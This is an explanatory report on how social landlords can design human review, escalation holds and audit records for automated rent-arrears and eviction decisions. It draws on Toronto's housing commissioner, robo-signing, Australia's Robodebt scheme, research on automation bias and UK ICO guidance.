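Despite its 58% resolution rate, the office may have saved fewer than 70 tenancies, because most arrears cases end without an eviction anyway. Before the office existed, the landlord carried out only about one arrears eviction for every 200 termination notices. The cases that reach the office are further along and harder, so a larger share of them would have ended in eviction, but the figures don't show how many. Some resolved cases may also have gone wrong later, for example because the tenant could not keep up the repayments.

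The longer trend in evictions looks encouraging. Toronto Community Housing's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) for February record more than 2,000 repayment agreements and about 60 evictions for arrears in 2025. In LeSage's time there were about 300 such evictions a year. But these are totals for the whole landlord, which had also changed its policies, and Toronto now has a separate corporation for seniors' housing. The figures therefore don't show how much the office contributed to the fall.

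The office's expansion could help show whether its work reduces evictions. At the end of 2021, the Office of the Commissioner of Housing Equity's *OCHE 2021 Work Plan Performance Appraisal* (2021) still described its role as covering senior and vulnerable tenants. The landlord could compare how evictions changed after the expansion among newly covered tenants and among those the office already served. If evictions fell much further among the newly covered tenants, the office probably helped. The pandemic would complicate the comparison, since the landlord's *Tenant Services Committee Public Minutes* (2025) identify it as the first trigger of large arrears. A landlord starting a similar office could get a clearer answer by introducing it in randomly chosen areas first.

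### Cost, delay and the cases it misses

An extra office costs money, but LeSage replied that settling a case early saves legal costs, including the $170 tribunal fee, which the landlord added to the tenant's debt. The saving on fees alone would be small, so the case for the office depends mostly on preventing evictions. If, for example, a review cost $500 and an eviction cost the landlord $5,000 in legal work, unpaid rent and reletting, the office would break even by preventing one eviction in every ten cases. It would cost the landlord more than it saved if most of the tenants who avoided eviction would have kept their homes without a review. The landlord's accounts, however, leave out what an eviction costs the tenant and the city's shelters.

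Delay is a stronger objection when the tenant is paying nothing. At a rent of $532, a two-month review would add $1,064 to the debt. But a tenant who kept paying $440.50, Gosling's rent at the start of 2006, would fall only $183 further behind over those two months, little more than the tribunal fee. If the review restored the subsidy, the debt would stop growing. The landlord can limit the harm by setting a deadline for the review and making sure the tenant keeps paying what they can.

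The office also gets involved too late to help some tenants. LeSage warned of "phantom evictions", in which tenants are frightened by a notice and move out before they reach the Commissioner. LeSage wanted the landlord to send no termination notice in the first month of arrears and to use that time for personal contact, much as English landlords should before they serve notice.

The office also doesn't cover evictions for behaviour, such as violence or damage to property. According to the February minutes, these now make up most of the evictions the landlord pursues, whereas arrears accounted for 25 of the 40 a month in LeSage's time. A tenant whose mental illness leads to complaints from neighbours may need independent review as much as one who can't complete a form.

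### The office in 2026

In February 2026 the landlord's board praised the office for meeting or exceeding all its goals except one it had not yet addressed. Toronto Community Housing's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026) for April record that Melanie Martin, the interim Commissioner, won the permanent post after a competitive search. At the same meeting the board received the office's latest half-yearly update without discussing it, and regular reports to a board are a weak safeguard if directors don't question them.

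Arrears owed to Toronto Community Housing rose by $0.6m in the second quarter of 2025, although 1,561 accounts returned to good standing, according to *TCHC's Q2 2025 Operational Performance Measures* (2025). In February the board asked managers to report on whether the landlord could forgive some large debts.

Critics say evictions are rising. The Bridge's *TCHC residents face ongoing disrepair as funding runs out* reports that evictions from social housing more than doubled in two years, according to figures obtained by a local group, and that tribunal data show substantially more eviction outcomes than the public figures. The landlord replied that eviction is always a last resort. The two sides may disagree partly because they count different things. The landlord can count applications to the tribunal, eviction orders or evictions carried out, and it usually publishes only the last and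 smallest number. Its board has said it would help to see all three. Without them, nobody can tell whether the landlord is starting fewer cases or settling more of them at the last minute.

### Using the model in an automated process

The most useful part of LeSage's design is that every case stops for review, including those that look simple. Gosling's case looked simple because the rent account showed a tenant who was charged a market rent and was not paying all of it. An automated system could be set up to prepare a court claim only after the reviewer had released the case, so that staff could not skip the review when they were busy.

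English landlords should consider placing the check earlier than Toronto did, before they send the notice. Most serve far fewer notices than Toronto's 5,000 a month, so a person can review each one.

The reviewer should not have a target for reducing arrears, and should be able to get the cause of the debt corrected. Refusing Gosling's eviction might only have delayed it for a month, but sending a colleague round with the income form might have solved the problem. A landlord with 800 homes can't justify an office like Toronto's, but several small landlords could share a reviewer or check each other's cases.

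Staff should also have to complete the file before they refer it. The Commissioner's office introduced a fuller checklist for this purpose and expected staff to try more thoroughly to settle the arrears themselves, and so refer fewer cases. Software can reject a file with a missing entry, but the landlord must decide what counts as an entry. LeSage wanted staff to hold at least one face-to-face meeting and to record attempted contacts separately from actual conversations. A reviewer could then see, for example, that staff had sent three unanswered letters but had not yet spoken to the tenant.

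The reviewer's decision must also reach the system that sends the letters. The landlord's staff knew within weeks of Mr. B.'s death that nobody was left to pursue at that address, but the letters continued for about seven months.

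## Does human review catch errors?

An independent reviewer like Toronto's Commissioner helps only by finding mistakes that the landlord's own staff missed. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers do this comes from banks, welfare agencies, courts and employers rather than housing. Much of it is discouraging, because people often approve whatever a system gives them, and the outputs they do reject aren't reliably the wrong ones.

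### Robo-signing

When a US lender goes to court to repossess a home, an employee normally swears an affidavit, a written statement under oath, confirming who owns the loan and how much the borrower owes. In 2010 it emerged that staff at large mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, had been signing these affidavits in bulk without checking the files. Critics called this robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan, who signed for the lender GMAC, testified that he handled up to 10,000 documents a month. At that rate, he would have had about one minute for each document in a month of 160 working hours.

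The Federal Reserve and three other regulators examined foreclosure processing at 14 servicers in late 2010. They found weak procedures, more concern for speed than for quality, poorly supervised contractors, and internal audits that had missed the problems. Most borrowers in the sampled files were far behind on their loans, but the examiners also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. This may explain why employees kept signing documents without checking them. If nearly every debt is real, an employee who does this is nearly always right and has no way of noticing the exceptions.

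In April 2011 the regulators ordered the 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to look for borrowers harmed by foreclosures in 2009 and 2010, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The servicers included Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, according to a list published by the OCC (2011), which supervises national banks. Six months after the order, American Banker reported that the servicers had only just started writing to 4 million borrowers.

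Lenders had often sold their loans on, so it could be hard to establish who owned the debt. Rent arrears are simpler in this respect because a social landlord knows which homes it lets. Landlords also serve far fewer notices, so they have much less excuse for haste. But an English landlord must also sign a statement of truth when it makes a possession claim, and whoever signs it can likewise do so without checking the facts.

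### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software spread the annual income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they failed, the government demanded repayment.

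Averaging a year's income across fortnights can produce a false debt. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and counts A$500 as income in each fortnight she claimed. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total, when she owes nothing.

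The law required the government to use people's actual income in each fortnight, and for years staff tried to find it. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the overview of the official inquiry, describes the older process. Each year staff picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, read each one and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, they obtained detailed pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt the mismatch itself became the evidence. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the notices so that people would have to respond online.

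In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. If someone didn't respond, the software averaged their income. Some people who did log in confirmed that their yearly total was right, without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had a debt based on averaging, 99,404 in all.

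The inquiry called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the inquiry also found "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The government refunded A$746m to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further A$1.75bn of debts. On 23 June 2026 a court approved another A$475m in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 claimants will share it, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

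However, adding staff to the same process would not have fixed it. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff did the work but still relied on the tax office figures if a person didn't reply. An employee averaging the student's income by hand would also calculate A$2,600.

Several people found the error. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income might be unlawful. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme raised accurate debts, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled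 the ombudsman during its investigation. It also found that another official, Mark Withnell, had misled colleagues while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corruption.

A landlord has less reason to make this mistake, because it records what it charges and receives each week and doesn't need to estimate the debt. The Australian government could also take money from people's benefits or tax refunds, while an English landlord has to ask for deductions from a tenant's benefit and needs a court order to evict. But Housing for Women's tenant, like the people who received Robodebt notices, had to disprove a debt that the other side could have checked.

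### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring a person to approve each decision, an obvious remedy after a failure like Robodebt, often makes matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that staff must be free to use their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong.

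Green thinks the assumption that human review catches errors is mostly false. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, has found that people often overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. US judges have erred in the opposite direction, often rejecting an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

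The usual remedies are also disappointing. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explanations can make people trust bad advice more. Green's explanation is that reviewers have a harder task than making the prediction themselves. An organisation adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

Green also argues that ineffective review does harm by making a bad tool look safe. An agency can praise the algorithm's accuracy when it wants to adopt it, then point to the human reviewer when someone objects. If something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong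 96% of the time. Green thinks the managers who chose such a system were more responsible than the officers. Housing for Women's managers similarly blamed one employee for many of their failings.

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a tool before using it. The agency writes a report showing that the tool suits the decision, that tests support it, and that experiments with the intended users show they can oversee it. The public or an elected body must then approve the report. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments can use surveillance technology only after a public meeting and the council's approval. After adoption, the agency must keep checking how staff use the tool.

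Green argues that how much software should do depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. The table shows how his four combinations of the two apply to landlords' work.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is not trustworthy | Mainly or only people, such as officers sorting messages that an untested model often mislabels | Only people, such as a manager deciding on an eviction without a secret risk score |
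| Tool is trustworthy | Mainly or only software, such as a tested program that calculates notice periods | Mainly or only people, such as a manager using a tested program that gathers the evidence |

Much of Green's evidence is about forecasts, which limits how far it applies to arrears. A judge has to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a housing officer can look up whether a payment arrived on 7 July. His argument is therefore stronger against asking officers to correct a risk score than against asking them to check a balance. He also mentions a contrary study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

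Robodebt is a harder case for his remedy because the scheme did go through institutions. Cabinet approved it, but the proposal never mentioned averaging. Publishing a report might have prevented this, because welfare groups and academics identified the flaw once they could see how the scheme worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the government open its business rules and algorithms to independent experts. A council could put such a report to its elected members. Most housing associations have no elected body above them, so their boards would have to ask a tenants' panel or an outside expert to look for what the managers had left out.

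### A test with 1,411 professionals

In a newer experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some participants used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one that the team had programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed some of the participants and held workshops.

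Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. According to the European Commission's summary, oversight did not prevent discrimination when people used the generic system. Participants showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, but their own biases still affected their choices. Fixing the software therefore helped more than having a professional review its advice.

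The participants rejected 45% of the recommendations, but a high rejection rate does not prove careful review. Suppose software proposes 100 possession notices, of which 20 are mistaken. The table compares three hypothetical officers.

| Officer | Mistaken notices stopped (of 20) | Sound notices stopped (of 80) | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejects 45% regardless of merit | 9 | 36 | 45% |
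| Checks each debt against bank records | 16 | 4 | 20% |

The officer who rejects 45% prevents nine mistaken notices, but would have done about as well by choosing at random. A manager who saw only the rejection rates would think this officer was the most diligent of the three. Green criticises official guidance for the same mistake, because it treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. If the software is right 99% of the time, a good reviewer should nearly always agree with it.

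Discrimination is also especially hard for a reviewer to find. One recommendation to hire a man over a similar woman may be reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. A wrong balance is visible in a single file if the officer has the bank receipts, so the experiment doesn't show that an officer would miss one. To find bias, a landlord needs to compare groups of tenants, as Camden planned to do, because asking each officer to watch for it is unlikely to work.

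### Employers who thought people were deciding

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, examined how human review works in recruitment, speaking to more than 30 employers about their recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. On 31 March it published its findings and, in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), called on businesses to review their own practices. *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most had believed that the software only supported a person's decision, according to *Meaningful human involvement*.

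In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone and can read every applicant's answers, but in practice studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red applicants as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and may have reviewed green applicants properly.

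If the software marks some possession notice cases "possible vulnerability" and others "no concerns", the reviewing officer will probably spend more time on the first group. But a tenant whose illness nobody has recorded will be in the second group, and the officer's brief review may be the last chance to spot the illness.

Employers understandably used such software to recruit faster for jobs that attract many applicants. ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that gets about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. At three minutes each, reading them all would take one person 500 hours, or more than 13 weeks. Landlords rarely face such numbers when they serve notices, but they may well face them when software sorts thousands of incoming messages into complaints and service requests. Landlords should therefore most expect officers to stop reading the messages at that stage.

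The ICO didn't audit these employers or measure how many applicants they wrongly rejected. The employers also volunteered, and firms willing to talk to a regulator may be more careful than most. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely, so their firms at least recognise that software is making the decision.

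### The case for automating more

If reviewers add so little, landlords might do better without them. One officer may serve a notice on a tenant whom another would phone about the same debt. An officer with a large caseload may take weeks to act, while the debt grows. Officers also have prejudices, and the experiment in Italy and Germany suggests that these can persist even when the software's advice is fair. Green himself cites research in which algorithms made predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. In Revealing Reality's (2025) research on recruitment, some members of the public initially thought automated decisions could be fairer, because people have personal biases.

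A rule also has practical advantages. A landlord can test it on thousands of old accounts before using it on a live one, and can publish it so that tenants know what to expect. If the rule is wrong, one correction fixes it for everyone, whereas a manager with 20 officers has to change 20 people's habits.

Treating like cases alike helps only if the rule correctly identifies which cases are alike. Robodebt was entirely consistent, which is why it was wrong about so many people with irregular work. A rule that uses only the balance would likewise treat technical arrears as missed rent. A landlord can add benefit dates to the rule, but it still can't account for a fact that nobody has entered, such as the death of a tenant's partner last week.

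Supporters of automation can fairly reply that Robodebt's rule was never tested. The department launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating the pilot, and planned to test the screens with users only after the launch. It already held files in which staff had obtained people's real pay records, so it could easily have tested averaging on them to see how many false debts the method produced. Landlords should run tests like this before automating any decision. Testing wouldn't have solved Robodebt's legal problem, which the department's managers already knew about.

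A wrong rule in the software can also affect every account overnight, rather than just the one caseload a careless officer handles, and thousands of letters may go out before anyone corrects it. It is therefore reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a rule than for a new member of staff.

The research in favour of algorithms also concerns questions whose answers can later be checked. If a model predicts that a tenant will miss next month's rent, the landlord can see a month later whether it was right. No later event shows whether it was reasonable to evict a family with young children, so there is no correct answer to test a model against. A landlord could train software to copy its managers' past decisions, but the software would then reproduce the inconsistency and prejudice it was meant to remove.

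The case for full automation is convincing when a rule covers nearly all the relevant facts, tests have shown that it works, and staff can easily undo a mistake. Tasks that meet these conditions include calculating notice periods, comparing a rent account with bank receipts, sending a first reminder after the benefit date has passed, and blocking a notice while a tenant's query is open. Human involvement can make these tasks less reliable, for example when an officer with an arrears target overrides the block at the end of the month. Green also accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

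### When a reviewer is more likely to find a mistake

The evidence suggests five conditions for useful review:

- enough time to read the file
- information that the software did not use
- authority to stop the action
- feedback on past decisions
- a judgement formed before seeing the software's score.

Time, which the robo-signers lacked, is the easiest to provide, at least for possession notices. Landlords can time a few thorough reviews to estimate how long officers need, then limit how many cases each officer handles in a day. A longer review achieves little if the officer spends it rereading the account that produced the error.

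Independent information probably matters most when a reviewer is checking whether a debt is real. Before Robodebt, staff who investigated Australian welfare payments could get pay records from employers, but staff in the 2015 manual version relied on the same annual figures as the software. For a possession notice, independent information means the landlord's bank receipts and the tenant's own messages, rather than a summary by the program that proposed the notice.

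Reviewers need the authority to have the cause of an error corrected, as well as the individual case. The Australian tribunal could cancel one person's debt but not change the calculation, so the next person received a demand based on the same calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems and for managers to respond. If an officer stops three notices in a month because the software has counted a suspended charge, someone should correct the software before it proposes another.

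Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong, and they learn very little about this from routine work. If a landlord proposes ten notices a week and 2% are mistaken, an officer who reviews them all will see about ten mistakes a year and can go for weeks without seeing one, so approving everything will seem to work well. Managers should tell officers whenever the landlord later withdraws a notice they approved or a judge finds that the debt was wrong. They can also add test files with known errors to the queue, and count both the errors each officer finds and the sound cases the officer wrongly rejects. The system must prevent anyone from sending a notice from a test file.

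Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. He calls the approach promising but not proven, and the research he cites wasn't about rent arrears. A landlord could try it by showing officers the account, the receipts and the correspondence without any risk score or recommendation. Officers would record whether to serve the notice, and why, before seeing the software's recommendation.

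Showing officers the software's recommendation only at the end of their review won't work fully if they know that the software selected every case in the queue, because the recommendation is then obvious before they open the file. Mixing in accounts that the software did not select would help, as long as officers can't tell which they are. The landlord could start with a few dozen cases, plant errors in some of them, show half the officers the recommendation at the start and half at the end, and compare how many of the errors each group finds.

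## How to design escalation and the audit record

A reviewer can't stop a mistaken possession notice after the software has sent it, or explain it later if nobody kept the figures behind it. Landlords therefore have to decide how a case reaches a reviewer and what record to keep of the review. No law or guidance gives English landlords a complete scheme for this, so the one below combines existing duties with safeguards that the ombudsman cases suggest. In the tables, "required" marks a duty in legislation, the Complaint Handling Code or the pre-action protocol. "Advised" marks guidance from the ICO or the Housing Ombudsman, and "inferred" marks a safeguard that the cases support but no source requires.

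### Allocating each step

A person should decide whether to take any step that would worsen the tenant's legal position, including their access to redress, or that staff can't easily undo. If any other step needs judgment or relies on data that may be wrong, software can prepare it for a person to approve. Software can take the remaining steps alone.

| Step | Changes legal position? | Easy to undo? | Needs judgment? | Reliable data? | Who acts | Basis |
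|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reminder, after the benefit date | No | Yes | No | Usually | Software | Inferred |
| Letter warning of court action | No | Yes | Yes | Not always | Software with approval | Inferred |
| Repayment plan before any notice | No | Yes | Yes | Not always | Software with approval | Affordability required, approval inferred |
| Repayment plan that legal action depends on | Yes | No | Yes | Not always | A person | Affordability required, the rest inferred |
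| Possession notice | Yes | No | Yes | Not always | A person | Inferred |
| Court claim or warrant | Yes | No | Yes | Not always | A person | Written reasons required for a claim on a mandatory ground, the rest inferred |
| Complaint receipt and deadline count | No | Yes | No | Yes | Software | Inferred |
| Opening a complaint | Only for the better | Yes | No | Usually | Software | Inferred |
| Defining the complaint | No | Yes | Yes | Not always | Software with approval | Definition required, approval inferred |
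| Treating an unhappy message as a service request | Yes | No | Yes | Not always | A person | Inferred |
| Rejecting or closing a complaint | Yes | No | Yes | Not always | A person | Open-minded investigation required, the rest inferred |

"Software with approval" is the weakest of the three arrangements, because an officer with a long queue can approve everything in it. It therefore appears in the table only for steps that staff can undo. For decisions in the "a person" rows, the reviewer should start from the original records rather than from a finished draft that only needs approval.

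The first three answers are much the same for every tenant, so a landlord can build them into the software's permissions. The answer about data depends on the account. A first reminder is safe to automate if the tenant's benefit dates are in the system, but without them the landlord may demand money that the tenant doesn't owe.

The table leaves out the ranking of accounts because an officer can't approve leaving tenants off the list without seeing who they are. Sampling unlisted accounts, as Camden could do, is a better check.

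### What should stop the process

Five events should put an account on hold, so that nobody can take further arrears action until a named person releases it.

| Trigger | What software can detect | What the reviewer must settle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed balance | An unanswered query about a payment or charge | Whether the bank receipts and tenancy agreement support the balance | Inferred, though consumer credit firms must do it |
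| Pending benefit claim | A claim date with no first payment | Whether the tenant has supplied the evidence, can expect to qualify and is paying the rest | Required before a court claim, inferred before a notice |
| Possible vulnerability | A flag, or a message that mentions illness or suicide | Whether the tenant needs support and could defend a claim | Early consideration required, hold inferred |
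| Open complaint | Any complaint from the same household | Whether the complaint affects the debt or how the landlord should pursue it | Inferred |
| Kept repayment plan | Instalments that arrive on time | If the tenant misses one, why they did | Postponing court action required, hold inferred |

A landlord could add a sixth trigger for a balance that changes sharply without a matching payment. It would have flagged the £8,000 difference between Housing for Women's first two demands.

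Software that searches messages for signs of distress will make mistakes, and the landlord should accept many false alarms to avoid missing a few real cases. A reviewer can clear a needless hold in a few minutes, for example when a tenant has written that they are "dying to get this sorted". But if the software misses a message from a tenant who says they can't see the point any more, the landlord may send them a notice next.

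Software also can't detect what nobody has recorded. The Housing Ombudsman's *Spotlight on: Knowledge and Information Management* (2023) found that landlords repeatedly failed to record residents' vulnerabilities, even after residents had told them several times. Some residents faced unfair court action as a result. In the survey for the Housing Ombudsman's *Follow up report* (2025), almost a third of 99 complaint handlers had received no training in recognising and recording vulnerabilities. Any member of staff should therefore be able to place a hold, including a plumber, who may be the first to see unopened post in the hall.

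### The hold and the person who releases it

A hold should stop arrears letters, notices and court claims. The tenant should still be able to pay, and staff should still be able to ring to offer help. Quarterly rent statements should continue because the protocol requires them.

The block has to sit in the system that sends the letters, because a program that doesn't read a note on the tenant's file will write to the tenant anyway. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists two preconditions for successful intervention in its framework for human oversight. The overseer must have the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must be available. According to Haringey's account of its automatic letters, the council had no workable action available. Landlords should ask for a block when they buy the software, and should test it every day by listing anything sent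 from a blocked account.

If an outside company chases the arrears, as Touchstone does for Housing for Women, the hold must also apply in that company's systems. The Housing Ombudsman advises landlords to include minimum standards for records in their contracts with such companies, and a landlord could require the hold in the same clause.

A hold should be easy to place, but only one named reviewer, or a deputy during absences, should be able to release it. Neither should have a target for reducing arrears. The reviewer should be a single person because shared responsibility can mean that nobody acts. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring process with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. Tasks can also go unseen in the software. At one recently merged landlord, according to the Housing Ombudsman, all staff could create tasks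 on the system, but only some could see them. If a hold goes into a queue that the reviewer can't see, it still protects the tenant, but their question goes unanswered.

Ten working days is a reasonable deadline for the review, since the Code gives landlords that long to answer a complaint once they have acknowledged it. No source applies this deadline to holds. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the case should go to their manager and stay on hold. If holds expired instead, the landlord would send the most unreviewed notices in its busiest months.

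Under this rule, arrears can grow while action is on hold. At a rent of £120 a week, a tenant who pays nothing will owe another £240 after two weeks. If staff neglect the queue, debts could grow until tenants have no hope of repaying them, as happened in Toronto when evictions almost stopped. Sending a senior manager a weekly list of overdue holds would reduce that risk. Some tenants may also repeat a dispute to gain time. If the landlord has already answered it and the tenant offers nothing new, the reviewer can release the hold within minutes.

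If a reviewer finds that the software has counted a charge it should have left out, the same error probably affects other tenants, so the reviewer should be able to have the rule paused as well as putting a hold on the one account. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit for AI, suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long it will last while developers fix the fault. Without a fallback, managers may keep a faulty rule running because they have no other way to get the work done.

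### Three minutes or thirty

Suppose a large landlord's software proposes 200 possession notices a month. Reviewing them takes 10 hours at three minutes each, or 100 hours at 30 minutes each, which is well over half of a full-time post.

In three minutes, a reviewer can read the balance, the latest letters and the software's suggestion. If a payment is missing from the account, all three will contain the same error. In 30 minutes, the reviewer can also compare the account with the bank receipts, read the tenant's messages, check the benefit claim and perhaps ring the tenant. Software can collect these documents beforehand so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them, but the reviewer still needs time to read them.

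If a reviewer's time costs £25 an hour, the longer review adds £2,250 a month. Housing for Women had to pay its tenant £2,500, so preventing one such case among the 200 would cover the extra cost. Most awards are smaller. Notting Hill Genesis had to pay £100 over its notice, and a landlord would need to prevent 23 cases like that each month to break even on compensation alone. The harm a wrongful notice does to the tenant, which doesn't appear in the landlord's accounts, is a stronger reason to spend the time.

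The timing of proposals also affects how many reviewers a landlord needs. If the software proposes all 200 notices on a Monday and managers want them out by Friday, reviewing them will take nearly three people working full-time. One reviewer can manage the same number in five hours a day if the software proposes ten a day over 20 working days. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and a landlord can enforce one by limiting how many cases the software may propose each day.

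### What the record should contain

The Housing Ombudsman says a good record makes clear who wrote it and when, and that staff should write it as close as possible to the events. It should avoid jargon and speculation, and give the reasons for every decision, including a decision to do nothing. The Ombudsman wrote these standards for landlords' records in general, so they leave out much that matters when software is involved. The ICO adds in its draft guidance that organisations should use systems that produce an audit trail of the key decision points, and should understand why the system did not prefer any alternatives it considered.

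| Field | What to store | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data as seen at the time | A fixed copy of the balance, dates and flags that the software used | Inferred |
| Rule or model version | The version number, its settings and when they took effect | Inferred |
| Output | What the software proposed, and any milder step it considered | Advised |
| Evidence consulted | The receipts, messages and calls that the reviewer checked | Advised |
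| Reason | The facts that decided the case, in words the tenant could follow | Advised, and required for a claim on a mandatory ground |
| Reviewer | Name, role, date and time | Advised |
| Messages sent | The text and date of every letter, email and text, with notes of calls | Inferred |
| Later correction | What changed, who changed it and which other tenants the error affected | Inferred |

The fixed copy is necessary because a rent account can change after the fact. Notting Hill Genesis's notice claimed £1,559.43, but once the tenant's payment reached her account, the balance shown for that day fell by about half. Anyone who opens the account today sees the lower figure and can't tell what the officer saw. For the same reason, staff should add a correction as a new entry and never overwrite the old one.

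These fields should cover fixed rules as well as AI. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review by LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that automated decision-making and AI often overlap but are different. A landlord that kept full records only for its AI tools might keep none for a rule like Haringey's, which sent letters without any AI.

Landlords should also control what staff may enter in the record. The Housing Ombudsman found landlords recording that residents had refused access without checking whether this was true. It recommended strict conditions before an operative can record a missed appointment, such as confirming that the resident knew about it. "Tenant has not responded" needs similar conditions. Housing for Women made this claim two days after replying to the tenant's email. The system could block the entry until an officer has searched every inbox and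 tried two ways of reaching the tenant.

### A completed record

In an invented case, a housing association tenant's rent is £120 a week. On 28 September 2026 she emails to say that £200 she paid on 14 September is missing from her account, and the software places a hold. A week later her balance reaches £1,020, above the landlord's £960 threshold for proposing a Ground 8 notice. The named reviewer, Dan Mensah, takes the case the next day.

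| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data as seen at the time | 5 October, 09:00. Balance £1,020. Last payment 24 August. Open query about £200. No benefit claim or vulnerability flag. |
| Rule or model version | Notice rule 4.2, in use since 1 June. Proposes a notice at eight weeks' rent (£960). |
| Output | Proposed a Ground 8 notice. The hold of 28 September blocked it. |
| Evidence consulted | Bank receipts, August to October. Tenant's email and bank statement. Phone call to tenant, 6 October, 10:20. |
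| Reason | The bank received £200 on 14 September without a reference number. The tenant owes £820, which is below the threshold. I refused the notice. |
| Reviewer | Dan Mensah, tenancy support manager, 6 October, 10:05 to 10:40 |
| Messages sent | 21 September: automatic letter claiming £780, when she owed £580. 7 October: apology, corrected statement and offer of a call about repayment. |
| Later correction | 8 October: finance credited the £200. 9 October: finance found six other tenants' payments without reference numbers and paused the notice rule until staff had credited them. |

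Six months later, an investigator could tell from this record that the rule had worked as written and that the error began when finance did not credit a payment. With only the live account, the investigator would see a debt of £820 on 5 October, and nobody could explain why the software had proposed a notice.

The "evidence consulted" field is the easiest to fill with something useless, such as "checked account". The system can help by listing the documents the reviewer opened, though opening a bank statement doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

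Mensah should have to write as much when he approves a notice as when he stops one. The ICO expects organisations to log every case in which a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. A landlord that logged only overrides would have almost no record of the notices it sent, which are the ones that can lead to tenants losing their homes. Another part of the ICO's toolkit asks for a log of human review decisions more generally, and landlords should follow that broader requirement.

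A complete record can still contain mistakes. In the Housing Ombudsman's follow-up survey, 49% of complaint handlers said that someone checked the accuracy of recorded data, 24% said nobody did and 26% didn't know. Access to information seems to have improved, since 26% reported problems compared with 56% in 2022, but the two surveys drew different volunteers and the later one was much smaller. Complaints to the Ombudsman about information and data management rose from 88 in 2022–23 to 451 the following year, and the maladministration rate among its findings on the subject rose from 79% to 90%.

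### Agents that take several steps

An AI agent makes the record harder to keep because it may take a dozen steps before a person sees the case. It might read the account, text the tenant, misunderstand a reply about their income, offer a repayment plan, and report a default when the tenant can't keep up the payments. A record of the last step would show only a broken plan, so the landlord needs an entry for each step to find the misunderstanding.

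In its call for evidence on AI agents, the ICO asks how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages, and how organisations record an agent's identity next to each action in tamper-evident logs. It also asks about summaries that show people what an agent did and whose data it used. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts these among 30 requests and notes that the call is not binding.

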